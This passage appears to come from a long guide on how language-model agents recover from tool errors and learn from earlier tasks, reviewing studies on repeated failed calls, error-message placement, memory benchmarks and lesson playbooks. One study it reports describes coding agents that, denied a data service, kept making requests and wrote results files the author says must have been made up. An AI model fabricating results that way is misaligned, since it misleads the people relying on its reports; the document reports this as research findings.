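$$G = \log \pi(a \mid C) - \log \pi(a \mid C')$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model writes the call. A positive gain means that the record made a repeat less likely. In simulated office tasks the gain was negative for all six models and for at least 90 percent of the individual test cases in each. The effect was about the same size, per word fragment of the call, when three of the models repaired faulty programs.

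Among four candidate calls, the failed call's average probability rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after the failure. When the models always wrote the most likely next word fragment, they produced exactly that call in 19 percent of cases on average after the failure, and in none before it. The rate after the failure was 43 percent for the smallest model and zero for two of the others.

A model might repeat a call because it doesn't understand the error message, or because it tends to copy text from its context. To separate these explanations, Gumaan replaced the error message with an acknowledgement that didn't indicate success or failure. The presence of the call alone accounted for 83 percent of the effect. Rewriting the message made almost no difference, even when the new version named the argument the model should have used. Quoting the failed call in the message made a repeat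 slightly more likely, and two failures of the same call made it even more likely.

Gumaan then had one of the models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work through 24 office tasks of up to six steps each, with different ways of recording failures. The agent counted as looping if it used up its steps and had repeated a call.

| How the harness treats a failed call | Tasks solved | Failed calls that repeat an earlier failed call | Runs ending in a loop |
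|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the call and the error message | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Also adds an instruction not to repeat it | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Replaces the call with a short description of the failure | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Keeps the record but blocks the model from writing the call again | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Uses both the description and the block | 33% | 7% | 4% |
| Deletes the failed step | 33% | 80% | 67% |

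Deleting the failed step was by far the worst option, because it restores the context that produced the failure. A model that always picks the most likely text will then produce the same call. An agent that samples with some randomness would probably loop less. The 80 percent repeat rate is close to the maximum, since the first failure in a run cannot be a repeat. Six identical failures in a row give a rate of five in six, or 83 percent.

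Blocking the call reduced repeats most clearly, but it solved no additional tasks. In one run under the standard record, the agent made the same faulty attempt to write a file five times. With the block, it made the call once, then tried again with pieces of the error message added as an extra argument. The exact repeat rate for the blocked run is zero, although the agent never dealt with the original fault. Gumaan also counted repeats after sorting each call's arguments, which catches a call with reordered arguments but not one with an added argument. A stricter rule would compare only the part of the call that caused the failure.

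The instruction not to repeat calls raised the number of solved tasks from 10 to 14 of 24, but its effect on repetition was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. With so few tasks and one very small model, the success rates are not a sound basis for deciding how to build a company's harness. The large difference between keeping, rewriting and deleting the failed step is worth checking in any agent.

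It is also unclear how far the copying effect extends to the much larger models that companies normally deploy. Within each model family, the larger version showed a smaller effect. Gumaan tested no model above 1.7 billion parameters and declined to predict the size at which the effect would disappear.

### How the error message reaches the model

Larger models can have the opposite problem and give up on calls they should repeat. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on three kinds of failure. After a temporary failure, such as a dropped connection, the agent should make the same call again. If the error names a wrong value, the agent should correct it. If the agent lacks permission, it should stop and tell the user. Any count of repetition loops therefore has to exclude sensible retries.

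When the harness left the error in the tool's reply, as harnesses normally do, five of six models correctly repeated the call after a temporary failure in at most 37 percent of cases. The sixth, Llama-3.1-8B, responded correctly 98 percent of the time. When the harness removed the failed exchange and restated the error in the user's message, the other five models almost always chose the right action after temporary and correctable failures.

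That change had a serious side effect in Llama models, which now kept calling tools after a permission error. For Llama-3.1-8B, adding the sentence "Do not call any tool again" produced no correct stops in 60 attempts, while a new user message placed after the failed exchange produced 59. Llama-3.3-70B stopped correctly 95 percent of the time with the ordinary record, 2 percent with the exchange removed, and 100 percent when the harness kept the exchange and put the same note in a new user message.

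These results don't directly contradict Gumaan's finding that removing the failed call helps. Woo and colleagues used a note that repeats the failed call's name and arguments, so the text a small model might copy stays in the context. The note also includes advice on what to do next, so the scores measure how well a model follows advice, which is easier than working out the right response alone.

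Woo and colleagues modified the software that runs the models to use the version that keeps the failed exchange. This raised the pass rate on explicit failures in ToolMaze, Zhu and colleagues' benchmark of tool failures, by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for those with 32 to 70 billion. It made no measurable difference on 24 longer tasks from another benchmark. The software recognised the kind of failure and gave correct advice for only about 30 percent of ToolMaze's explicit errors, which probably limited the gain.

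The most striking results came from a coding agent that had to fetch data from a service it was not allowed to use. With the new message, the agent reported the problem after a single request in all 12 runs. Without the message, one of the two models tested made an average of 7.7 requests and wrote a results file in a third of its runs, while the other averaged 3.8 requests and wrote one in half of its runs. The models must have made up these results. Each model had only six such tasks, so the fractions are rough.

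The advice to retry can cause harm. If the accounting software saves an invoice but the connection drops before it replies, the agent sees a failure, and retrying creates a duplicate. Woo and colleagues recommend limiting the advice to calls that only read data or are safe to repeat, but their software does not check whether a call qualifies. Before retrying any other call, the harness should check whether the original went through.

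### Errors that agents fix unaided

In the trajectories that Duan and colleagues labelled, agents recovered from 725 of the 1,403 errors, or about 52 percent, without assistance. The recovery rate was 54.8 percent in desktop tasks and 32.8 percent in web tasks. Half of the recoveries in desktop tasks took no more than two steps, although the slowest took 78.

The rate also depends on the model. On desktop tasks in which all three tested models made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 43.8 percent of its errors, Kimi K2.5 from 52.7 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 64.4 percent. Recovery typically took two steps for all three.

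Agents that recovered from only some of their errors in a task were no more likely to complete it than agents that recovered from none. They completed 60.0 percent of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0 percent when they recovered from only some, and 20.6 percent when they recovered from none. A company should therefore count recovered and unrecovered errors separately and not treat a single recovery as a success.

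An earlier recovery might help an agent deal with a similar error later in the same task. Duan and colleagues tested this by pairing each error the agent had recovered from with every error that began afterwards. The agent recovered from the later error in 76.0 percent of the 200 pairs where both errors were of the same type, compared with 47.5 percent of the 413 pairs where the types differed. Among same-type pairs with both recovery times known, the later recovery took no more steps than the earlier one in 79.4 percent.

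This is consistent with an agent reusing a solution that is still in its context, but also with some types of error being easy to fix. An agent that can get out of a wrong menu once can probably do it again, whether or not it remembers the first time. The study doesn't compare these errors with cases where the agent had met the same type of error earlier and failed to resolve it, which would help separate the two explanations.

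In all 200 same-type pairs, the agent fixed an error and then made another of the same type. It may have learned how to repair the mistake, but it had not learned to avoid it. For the invoice agent, that may be acceptable when the mistake is a failed search, but less so when the agent sends a supplier the wrong amount and asks for the money back.

A monitor that interrupts the agent at every error would waste effort on errors the agent is about to fix. Duan and colleagues developed a method that predicts, when an error begins, whether the agent will recover. Depending on the model, it identified 59 to 75 percent of the errors that stayed unresolved. They did not test whether intervening in those cases led to more completed tasks.

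### Similar failures in later tasks

Errors on different tasks seldom look identical, so the evaluator needs a way to decide whether two errors are the same. In *DeepEdu-F*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) automated this decision for a run of 500 financial calculation tasks, during which an agent added lessons to a written playbook. The agent failed 142 tasks, and a language model had described the error and its probable cause for each one. An embedding model then turned each description into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers. Nguyen and colleagues counted two failures as related if the cosine similarity of their descriptions exceeded 0.8, where 1 means the two lists point in the same direction.

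By this measure, 115 of the 142 failures (81 percent) resembled at least one later failure. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that related mistakes kept returning despite the lessons. They may be right, but the 81 percent is weak evidence.

Each failure, however, has many chances to match a later one. The first of the 142 can match any of the 141 that follow. If the failures were unrelated and any two descriptions had a 3.7 percent chance of scoring above 0.8, an average of 81 percent of the failures would still have at least one later match. Even a 1 percent chance would give 46 percent. Without a chance baseline, a reader can't tell how much of the result reflects recurring mistakes.

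The paper's other figures are more informative. It reports that 51.4 percent of the failures resembled at least five later ones and 12.0 percent resembled at least twenty. In the chance calculation, about a fifth would have at least five matches and almost none would have twenty. The failures therefore form clusters, but descriptions can cluster because they concern the same formula or because the model that wrote them uses the same phrases for different mistakes.

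Three checks would settle much of this:

1. Have an expert read a random sample of pairs on both sides of the threshold, without seeing the scores, and judge whether each pair has the same cause.
2. Calculate how often pairs that the expert considers unrelated score above 0.8, and use that rate as the chance baseline.
3. Repeat the count at other thresholds, such as 0.7 and 0.9, to see how much the result depends on the choice.

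The choice of 0.8 is not obvious, since the same system requires a similarity of 0.9 when it looks for playbook entries that might be redundant. The two thresholds need not agree, because they apply to different kinds of text, but each needs its own justification.

Even with a validated threshold, the 81 percent would not be a recurrence rate, because the calculation ignores the tasks that the agent solved. Suppose the agent misapplies a formula in task 10, uses it correctly 60 times, and misapplies it again in task 490. The first failure counts as one that came back, although the agent failed only 1 of the 61 later tasks that required the formula. The share of failures with a later match also tends to rise with the length of the run, even if the agent makes errors at a constant rate. To measure learning, the evaluator has to group the tasks by the formula or rule they require and calculate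 the failure rate on later tasks in each group.

### Errors that return after a correction

The worst recurring errors are those that someone has already corrected. A well-known example comes from Project Vend, in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had an agent run a small shop in its office for about a month in 2025. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, was based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and managed stock and prices. After an employee questioned its generous discounts, Claudius announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but it soon offered them again.

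A single recurrence shows that a correction did not last, but it doesn't give a recurrence rate. To calculate one, Anthropic would have to count the later conversations in which Claudius could have offered a discount and find the share in which it did. It would also have to check the trajectories to see whether the decision to stop offering discounts was in the agent's context each time, since the harness may not have saved it.

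Anthropic described the second phase in December 2025. It suggested that Claudius had struggled partly because it lacked suitable tools, so it gave Claudius a system for customer records and better web search and browsing. It also added two agents, one of them a "CEO" named Seymour Cash. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, Cash set business goals and approved strategies, in response to the naive pricing of the first phase. The shop moved to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and opened in New York and London. Anthropic reported that the business was now profitable and that weeks of negative margins had largely ended.

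Because so much changed at once, the improvement can't be credited to the tools, the models or the supervising agent alone. Profit is also an indirect measure of recurrence, since a shop can keep giving unwise discounts and cover the cost with higher prices elsewhere. If the supervisor rejects a bad discount, the customer pays full price and Claudius's repeated mistake doesn't appear in the sales records. To find out whether Claudius learned from the correction, an evaluator should count the discounts it proposes, including those the supervisor rejects.

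## Testing whether an agent learns from earlier tasks

A recurrence rate follows one known error. It does not tell a company whether everything its agent has saved (notes, rules and skills) makes the agent better at its work. To find out, a tester can use the design of Huang and colleagues' paired runs. The agent works twice through a task stream, which is an ordered series of related tasks, once with its retained experience and once with that experience cleared after every task. The model, the instructions, the tools, the grader and the order of tasks stay the same. The gain is the difference between the two scores:

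$$\text{gain} = S_{\text{kept}} - S_{\text{cleared}}$$

Stream tests for language agents go back to *StreamBench* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2024), and several larger benchmarks appeared in 2025 and 2026. They differ in whether they include the second run and in how much feedback the agent gets on its mistakes.

### Why a rising score is not enough

Suppose the invented invoice agent gets 80 percent of a set of difficult invoices right in January and 90 percent in March. It may have learned from the clerk's corrections, or more suppliers may have switched to electronic invoices, which are easier to read. If a copy with its memory cleared rises from 80 to 88 percent, retained experience accounts for only 2 points of the 10-point gain.

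A benchmark can also make an agent appear to learn when it doesn't. *Continual Learning Exam* (CLE Team, 2026) contains 120 professional jobs, each a ladder of five assignments, and an agent that fails one assignment cannot attempt the rest of that ladder. The best system, Anthropic's Claude Code with the model Claude Opus 5, passed 66 percent of the second-level assignments it reached, 69 percent of the third-level ones and 85 percent of the fourth-level ones (calculated from the published pass rates). This rise may not reflect learning, because the system reached the fourth level on only 47 of the 120 ladders, and those were probably the easier ones.

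Every system in the exam keeps its memory throughout, and the paper acknowledges that measuring the value of retained knowledge would take a separate run with the harness reset before each job. The main result, that the best system completed 47.7 percent of the 600 assignments, therefore measures how well agents do long professional work but not how much they learned during the exam.

The tester also has to decide whether "cleared" covers only the agent's notes or also the records of its earlier work. If last month's entries remain in the accounting software, an agent without notes can still look up how it booked the previous invoice from the same supplier. The gain then measures only how much the notes help beyond what the records already provide. Companies usually want to know this, but wiping the records too will produce a larger gain.

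An agent that learns also makes extra model calls to write and check its notes, and extra computation can raise a score without any learning. *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) controls for this with an agent that proposes and tests updates exactly as the learning agent does but never installs them.

### Task order and repeated runs

The order of tasks can change which memory method looks best. *Evo-Memory* (Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2025) tested agents based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on household and science tasks in text-based simulations, once from easy to hard and once from hard to easy. ExpRAG, which retrieves the most similar earlier tasks, and ExpRecent, which keeps condensed records of the latest ones, each solved 57 percent of the tasks when the easy ones came first. When the hard ones came first, ExpRAG solved 69 percent and ExpRecent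 60 percent. Wei and colleagues suggest that solutions to hard tasks are more useful for later tasks. A company can't choose the order in which its tasks arrive, so it should test several orders, including the one in its own records.

Repeated runs matter more for a stream of tasks than for separate tasks, because one misleading note from the third task can harm the agent's results on the next fifty. A stream of 200 tasks is closer to one observation than to 200, so the tester has to repeat the whole stream. In *PAST-Bench*, Xue, Ding and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of an agent framework three times each. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gain was 0.13 for the original and 0.15 for their improved version, with standard deviations of 0.04 and 0.06. They conclude that the difference is too small to count as a stable improvement.

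### Transfer between kinds of task

An agent's average score can rise even when learning one kind of task makes it worse at another. To detect this, the tester needs a fixed set of test tasks for each kind and has to score the agent on every set after each stage of learning. The agent must not save anything from these tests, or they become part of its training.

In an invented example, the invoice agent first learns to handle early-payment discounts (A) and then credit notes (B). The scores are percentages of difficult test documents.

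| Stage | Score on A | Score on B |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 50 | 40 |
| After learning on A | 70 | 46 |
| After learning on B | 62 | 65 |

Forward transfer is the effect of earlier learning on a kind of task the agent has not practised yet. Here it is 46 − 40 = +6 points, because experience with discounts helped a little with credit notes. Backward transfer is the effect of new learning on a kind of task the agent practised earlier. Here it is 62 − 70 = −8 points, so the agent lost 8 of the 20 points it had gained on discounts. A tester who measured only at the beginning and the end would see both scores rise and miss this loss.

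With 100 different documents in each test, a difference of 8 points has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. Using the same documents at every stage narrows the margin, but the tester would still need to repeat the stream before blaming the difference on the lessons about credit notes.

Cheng and colleagues found harmful transfer over 12 rounds of program repair, in which the agent could revise a short written instruction after each round. In one comparison, the agent had learned a rule from tasks about errors at the edges of a range. The average score on hidden tests was 0.775 with no updates, 0.713 when the harness supplied the new rule for every kind of task, and 0.816 when the harness supplied the same rule only for the kind of task the agent had learned it from.

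They then ran 27 streams in random orders with the model Qwen3-Coder-Next. Keeping a separate instruction for each kind of task scored 0.055 higher than never updating and 0.063 higher than one shared instruction, so the shared instruction did slightly worse than never updating. However, a kind of task with no instruction of its own gets the original one, which rules out forward transfer. The method also needs a label that identifies the kind of task, which a real invoice doesn't have.

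### What retained experience adds

PAST-Bench is the clearest application of the with-and-without comparison. It has 204 tasks grouped into 26 scenarios, and each task starts in a fresh conversation. Early tasks in a scenario typically introduce a preference, a procedure or a correction, and later ones require it without restating it. In one scenario, the agent learns that outside observers may appear in meeting summaries but must not receive the source note. In a later task, it must share a note with "the people who should receive it". One agent sent the note to all four participants, including the observer, without checking its memory.

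Further tasks check whether something other than learning explains a good score, for example by removing the earlier information or adding irrelevant details. Xue and colleagues tested seven models in an agent framework called Hermes, and all seven did better with retained experience. Overall gains ranged from 0.13 for MiniMax-M2.7 to 0.24 for GPT-5.4, but the benefit varied widely with the kind of task.

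| Ability | What a later task requires | Gain across the seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Applying a stored fact or preference | 0.23 to 0.37 |
| Procedural reuse | Carrying out a stored procedure of several steps | 0.03 to 0.19 |
| Information gathering | Looking up a stored reference at the right moment | 0.05 to 0.11 |
| Update | Using a corrected value and not the old one | 0.12 to 0.36 |

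Some of this gain comes from the design, because an agent without memory cannot know who must not receive the note. The comparison therefore mostly measures whether an agent can save a fact and find it again. The smaller gains on procedures are closer to what people mean by getting better at a job. The information-gathering tasks do not test learning from earlier tasks, because the benchmark places the reference in memory before the scenario begins.

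The tasks are also synthetic. AI coding agents wrote them, and at least one of three researchers checked each scenario. MiniMax-M2.7 does the grading that requires judgement. In a check of 48 answers, its score was within 0.25 of the average human score on 69 percent of them, while two human graders were within 0.25 of each other on 98 percent.

Retained experience can also hurt performance. Using MiniMax-M2.7, the Agent-Zero framework scored 0.08 lower with its memory than without it, and 0.27 lower on the tasks that required a stored fact.

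The gain from memory can grow even when the agent performs worse. Xue and colleagues added a rule to Hermes that blocks certain answers until the agent has consulted its memory. The score with memory fell from 0.66 to 0.55, but the gain rose from 0.13 to 0.17 because the score without memory fell further, from 0.53 to about 0.38. Reporting only the gain would make this change look like an improvement, so reports should always include both scores.

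Two agents can also reach the same gain in different ways. Hermes and another framework, nanobot, both gained 0.13 with MiniMax-M2.7, but the records of nanobot's runs gave weaker evidence that it had saved the right information and later used it. Such records are not enough to prove that a note caused a success. As a stronger test for future work, Xue and colleagues propose deleting or corrupting the note to see whether the agent's behaviour changes. The invoice company could easily do this with any note it suspects is useless.

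### Plain history as a competitor

The cleared run shows whether memory helps. Testing whether an elaborate memory system is worth building also requires a comparison with an agent that just gets the records of earlier tasks in its context. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) found that this plain approach outperformed dedicated memory systems. It also found that agents often read too much into their latest observations or failed to reuse what they had learned.

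Xiao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Harness for Agentic Continual Learning*, extended the comparison to three benchmarks. Alongside Continual Learning Bench they used MemoryBench, which consists of long writing tasks, and MemoryArena, which has linked tasks such as travel planning and shopping. They ran each stream three times with Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Because the benchmarks use different scales, they report a normalized gain:

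$$g = \frac{r_{\text{method}} - r_{\text{stateless}}}{r_{\text{max}} - r_{\text{stateless}}}$$

Here $r_{\text{stateless}}$ is the score of the agent without memory and $r_{\text{max}}$ is the highest possible score. If the agent scores 60 out of 100 without memory and 70 with it, the normalized gain is 0.25, because memory added 10 of the 40 points the agent was missing. If memory raised the score from 90 to 100, the normalized gain would be 1.0.

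Putting the full history in the context gave an average gain of 0.164, and retrieving only the five most relevant records gave 0.168. Mem0, a widely used memory system, gave 0.131, and four methods that distil lessons or rewrite the prompt gave between 0.034 and 0.092. Some combinations of method, model and task did worse than having no memory, and the lowest result was −0.134, for a prompt-rewriting method with Gemini on the writing tasks.

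ReHarness, Xiao and colleagues' own method, had the highest average, 0.240. Most systems write a note after a task and don't change it later. ReHarness revises the notes it retrieved for a task based on the result, so a note that misled the agent can be narrowed before it does so again. On Continual Learning Bench with Claude, the gain was 0.217 with this revision and 0.144 without it, and the lower figure was less than either form of plain history achieved.

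Xiao and colleagues also had the agent repeat each task using notes it had just revised based on that task's result, and the gain jumped to 0.335. They present this as a check that the revisions are meaningful, not as a fair score. It also shows how much testers can inflate a result by testing an update on the same task that produced it.

ReHarness's average advantage over plain history is statistically significant, but not by a wide margin (adjusted p-values of 0.039 and 0.043), and its own developers ran the comparisons. Results also differed widely between tasks. With Claude, ReHarness gained 0.408 on sales prediction and 0.009 on poker, but lost 0.019 on questions about cohort studies.

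Evo-Memory suggests a similar conclusion for older models. It turns ten existing datasets into task streams and compares more than ten memory methods. ExpRAG, which is close to plain history with retrieval, beat most of the more complex designs. Wei and colleagues' own method, ReMem, did best in the interactive environments, solving 78 percent of those tasks with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It lets the agent discard unhelpful memories while it works.

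How much of ReMem's advantage comes from learning depends on which agent it is compared with. The basic agent solved 24 percent of tasks, but an agent that reasons between actions and stores nothing from earlier tasks solved 57 percent. ReMem also reasons between actions, so its 21-point lead over the second agent is a better estimate of the effect of its memory than its 54-point lead over the basic agent. The most direct comparison would be between ReMem with its memory intact and ReMem with its memory cleared.

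ReMem tended to help more on datasets whose tasks resemble one another. The correlation between similarity and improvement was 0.72 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.56 with Claude, though each figure is based on a small number of datasets. On exam questions and single tool-use tasks, ReMem's average with Claude was only 4 points above the basic agent's. An invoice agent that sees the same suppliers every week is better suited to this kind of learning than an assistant that gets a new type of request each time.

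### How much feedback the agent gets

All of these results depend on what the agent finds out after a task.

| Test | What the agent learns from |
|---|---|
| PAST-Bench | A preference, procedure or correction that appears in an earlier task |
| Evo-Memory | Whether its answer or attempt was correct, after every task |
| Continual Learning Exam | A pass or fail; in one setting also the category of the failed requirement, with one chance to revise |
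| Xiao and colleagues' comparison | A score after every task |
| Cheng and colleagues' program repair | The visible tests that its programs failed |

None of these tests routinely gives the agent a complete reference answer, but a reliable verdict after every task is still more than most deployments can offer. The verdict also arrives before the next task starts. At the invented invoice company, the clerk checks every entry, which is unusual, but her corrections arrive only on Friday, when the agent may already have repeated a mistake all week.

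If the clerk checked only 20 of the week's 200 entries, she would find about one of the 10 errors. An agent that stores every unchallenged entry as a good example would then store the other nine. Storing failures can hurt later performance. In Evo-Memory, when Wei and colleagues kept failed attempts in memory along with successful ones, ExpRAG's success rate with Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 59 to 25 percent on household tasks, but only from 53 to 51 percent on science tasks.

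Unreliable feedback causes a related problem. In poker, luck can hide whether a decision was good, and Xiao and colleagues blame this for ReHarness's poor result there. Feedback from sales figures and customer ratings is often more like poker results than like the result of a database query with one right answer.

The gains in these benchmarks are therefore best read as what agents can achieve when feedback is prompt, frequent and mostly accurate. Real feedback is sometimes more informative, as when a clerk explains why a tax code was wrong instead of only marking it wrong. A company can estimate its own gain by replaying stored invoices and giving the agent only as many corrections, and as quickly, as its staff could keep providing.

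In the Continual Learning Exam, telling agents which category of requirement they had failed and letting them revise once raised completion by a median of only 5.3 percentage points across 17 combinations of model and harness. Agents received the hint and the second attempt together, so part of the increase may come from the second attempt alone.

### Cost as a second outcome

An agent that learns has to record its experience and reread it later, so a test should report cost per task alongside the success rate. Cost rises quickly if the agent rereads all its earlier records for each new task. An agent processing 200 invoices this way would read old records 19,900 times in total, compared with fewer than 1,000 times if the harness retrieved only the five most relevant records for each invoice.

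The method that uses the fewest tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, is not always the cheapest. Xiao and colleagues found this when they ran Continual Learning Bench with Claude.

| Method | Tokens | Approximate cost | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five most relevant records | 52.7 million | $85 | 0.165 |
| ReHarness | 41.6 million | $254 | 0.217 |
| Full history | 142.1 million | $314 | 0.191 |

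ReHarness writes far more text than the other two. Providers charge more for text a model writes than for text it reads, and the difference is larger when they discount repeated input. Step counts can be misleading in the same way. ReMem cut the average number of steps in the household tasks from 22.6 to 11.5, but each step can include several rounds of reasoning and memory editing.

Using more tokens doesn't always raise an agent's score. With MiniMax-M2.7, Xue and colleagues' improved version of Hermes used about 2.5 times as many tokens per task as the original, but both scored 0.66 with memory.

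The cost of improvement also varies widely between models. In the Continual Learning Exam, Claude Opus 5 completed 33 more assignments when given feedback and a second attempt, which raised the bill from $411 to $721. GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model, completed 32 more for an extra $10, but its final total was 199 assignments, compared with 286 for Claude Opus 5. These are single runs, so the exact differences are uncertain. The invoice company would also have to count the clerk's time, which may well cost more than the tokens.

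## Turning feedback into changes to prompts and workflows

An agent learns from a failure only if a person or a program turns the failure into a change that applies to later tasks. The change can be a sentence in the prompt, a correction step in the workflow, a program that replaces part of the agent's reasoning, or an update to the model's weights. Each of these starts with the same work on a single case.

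### From one failure to one lesson

The hypothetical invoice agent enters the invoice date 03/04/2026 as 4 March. On Friday the clerk changes the entry to 3 April. Turning that change into a lesson takes six steps.

1. **Collect the trajectory.** The harness retrieves the prompt, the invoice, the tool calls and their replies, and the entry before and after the correction. Without the original prompt, nobody can tell whether the agent already had an instruction about dates.
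2. **Confirm the failure.** The company checks the clerk's date against other evidence, such as the delivery note, and makes sure that the agent made the wrong entry and not a colleague.
3. **Diagnose the cause.** The agent may have misread a blurred scan or taken a day-first date for a month-first one. It may also have copied the date correctly into a tool that expects the month first.
4. **Draft a lesson.** The lesson describes the situation, the mistake and what to do instead.
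5. **Decide its scope.** It can apply to one supplier, one kind of invoice or all invoices.
6. **Place it.** It can go into the prompt, a check that runs after the agent, a stored skill or a tool.

A wrong diagnosis makes the remaining steps useless. If the accounting software swapped the day and the month, teaching the agent to read dates will not help. The agent should send dates in a format that the software cannot misread, such as 2026-04-03.

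The scope of a lesson is the next most common problem. Suppose 40 invoices a week have dates that could be read as day first or month first. Thirty come from suppliers who write the day first, and the agent misreads 6 of them. The other 10 come from American suppliers who write the month first, and the agent reads them all correctly. The table shows the expected results if the agent follows each lesson perfectly.

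| Lesson | Day-first dates wrong | Month-first dates wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| "Supplier X writes the day first" (X sends 5 of the 30) | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| "Always read the day first" | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| "Use the format of the supplier's other dates; if they leave doubt, ask the clerk" | 0 | 0 | 0, plus some questions |

The lesson about supplier X is true but too narrow, because the agent will make the same mistake with the next supplier. The lesson to always read the day first is too broad and produces more errors than it removes. The last lesson works because the agent can use it to find out the format. An invoice dated 25/04/2026, for example, shows that the supplier writes the day first.

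Some systems store lessons separately by scope. *RIZZ* (2026) describes an agent with local, task-family and global playbooks (written collections of lessons). A lesson should move to a broader playbook only when evidence from several branches supports it. Cheng and colleagues' program-repair results are a good reason for this caution, because a rule that helped one kind of task lowered the average when the agent received it for every task.

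### What a diagnosis can rest on

A failed test is strong evidence that something went wrong but weak evidence of why. *Holding a Steady Course* (Fan, Steenhoek and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into KEEL, a system that learns skills and lessons from an agent's work. KEEL treats a passed check as evidence only for the property it tested. After a failed check, it stores advice on what to do differently only if the trajectory contains direct evidence of the cause. Otherwise, it stores only what to inspect next time. If a check on the invoice agent's work found a due date earlier than the invoice date, that would justify the lesson "compare the two dates before saving", but not yet a lesson about date formats.

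An expert can explain an error as well as supply the right value. The clerk knows, for example, that a supplier is Danish or that its scanner is poor. But she usually sees one case at a time and can generalise from it too quickly, so her explanation needs checking against other invoices.

A model can judge an agent's decisions without a recorded correct answer, but it may accept a mistaken explanation. Agent Gym, a framework from Google Cloud for evaluating and correcting deployed agents, uses a model to compare the agent's decisions with the company's written rules. It reports a violation only when three separate runs agree. This removes many random errors, but if the model misinterprets a rule, it will probably do so in all three runs.

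These grounds complement each other. The invoice company could use tests to confirm failures and a judging model to sort them into groups, then have the clerk, whose time is limited, determine the cause of the largest or most expensive groups.

### Lessons that accumulate in the prompt

The idea of an agent that learns by writing about its own failures goes back to Reflexion, which Shinn and colleagues published in 2023. A Reflexion agent writes a comment on what went wrong and stores it, so that it can avoid the mistake in later attempts without any change to the model's weights.

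As such notes accumulate, they need to be organized. Having the model rewrite all of them after each task can make the agent less accurate. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of an earlier method, Dynamic Cheatsheet, on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to operate simulated applications such as email. After 60 steps, the notes contained 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7 percent. At the next step, the model compressed the notes to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1 percent, below the 63.7 percent it achieved without notes. This is a single case, but the same thing could happen whenever a model has to reproduce a long text to change one line.

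Agentic Context Engineering (ACE), the method the paper proposes, keeps a playbook of separate entries and never rewrites the whole text. Each entry has an identifier and two counters that record how often it seemed helpful or harmful.

1. The **generator** attempts a task with the playbook in its prompt and marks which entries helped or misled it.
2. The **reflector** reads the trajectory and any feedback, works out what went right or wrong, and extracts lessons. It can refine them over several rounds.
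3. The **curator** turns the lessons into a few short entries.
4. Ordinary software adds the new entries and updates the counters. It also compares entries by meaning and removes duplicates.

The generator, reflector and curator can all be the same model with different instructions. In the main tests, all three were DeepSeek-V3.1. Because step 4 doesn't involve a language model, an edit to one entry cannot damage another.

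After learning from training tasks, ACE raised DeepSeek-V3.1's average on AppWorld from 42.4 to 59.4 percent. Much of the gain came from the itemised edits. On tasks of normal difficulty, the average was 53.3 percent without ACE, 56.9 percent when the model rewrote the whole text and 70.3 percent with itemised edits. Other models gained less. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, rose from 34.6 to 40.5 percent.

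The gain also depends on the feedback. In AppWorld, faulty code usually causes an error that ACE can learn from, and ACE reached 57.2 percent there even without the correct answers. On FiNER, a benchmark for labelling items in financial documents, a wrong label causes no error. ACE improved accuracy on it by 7.6 points with the correct answers and by only 0.4 points without them. When ACE had to learn during the test without correct answers, accuracy fell by 3.4 points. Entering invoices is more like FiNER than AppWorld, because the accounting software accepts most wrong entries.

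A long playbook also makes every task more expensive. In one comparison on AppWorld, ACE increased the input per task from about 172,000 to 366,000 tokens. In a separate test with GPT-5.1, however, the provider's discount for repeated input applied to 91.8 percent of the input.

### Later tests of ACE

*Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ACE produces a good playbook every time. The researchers ran ACE's learning procedure three times in each of eleven settings, which combined three open models of 9 to 31 billion parameters with different benchmarks and kinds of feedback. Of the eleven playbooks from the first runs, five helped, two made little difference and four lowered success by more than 5 points.

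Repeating the procedure could turn a gain into a loss. Qwen3.8-27B scored 78.4 on AppWorld without a playbook. When the reflector received the result of every test, the three playbooks led to scores of 82.5, 58.9 and 30.0, though the runs differed only in the order of the training tasks and the randomness of the model's text. When the reflector received only a pass or fail, all three playbooks lowered the score, one of them by 69.6 points. On household tasks, however, the same model's first playbook raised the success rate from 74.9 to 97.5 percent.

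One harmful rule on AppWorld was too general, like the date lesson "always read the day first". It told the agent always to include a non-empty answer when reporting a task as complete, but many of the tasks expect no answer. With this and related rules in its prompt, the model gave an answer on 69.0 percent of those tasks, compared with 37.5 percent without them. The reflector, the model that judges the rules, had nevertheless marked this one as helpful 123 times and never as harmful. It could tell that the agent had followed the rule, but not how the same task would have gone without it.

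These results are harder to reconcile with a robustness test by Zhang and colleagues. When they told the reflector to produce harmful lessons at every fifth step, FiNER accuracy fell only from 78.3 to 76.1 percent. Their model, DeepSeek-V3.1, is much larger than those Pham and colleagues used, which may explain part of the difference. A bad entry about one financial label also affects only questions on that label, whereas a bad entry about completion reports could affect every AppWorld task, because each task ends with one.

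Pham and colleagues propose measuring the effect of lessons by experiment. Their method, Randomized Block Curation, sorts a playbook into eight blocks of related lessons. For each practice task, it includes or omits each block at random with equal probability. The effect of block $j$ is then the difference in average success:

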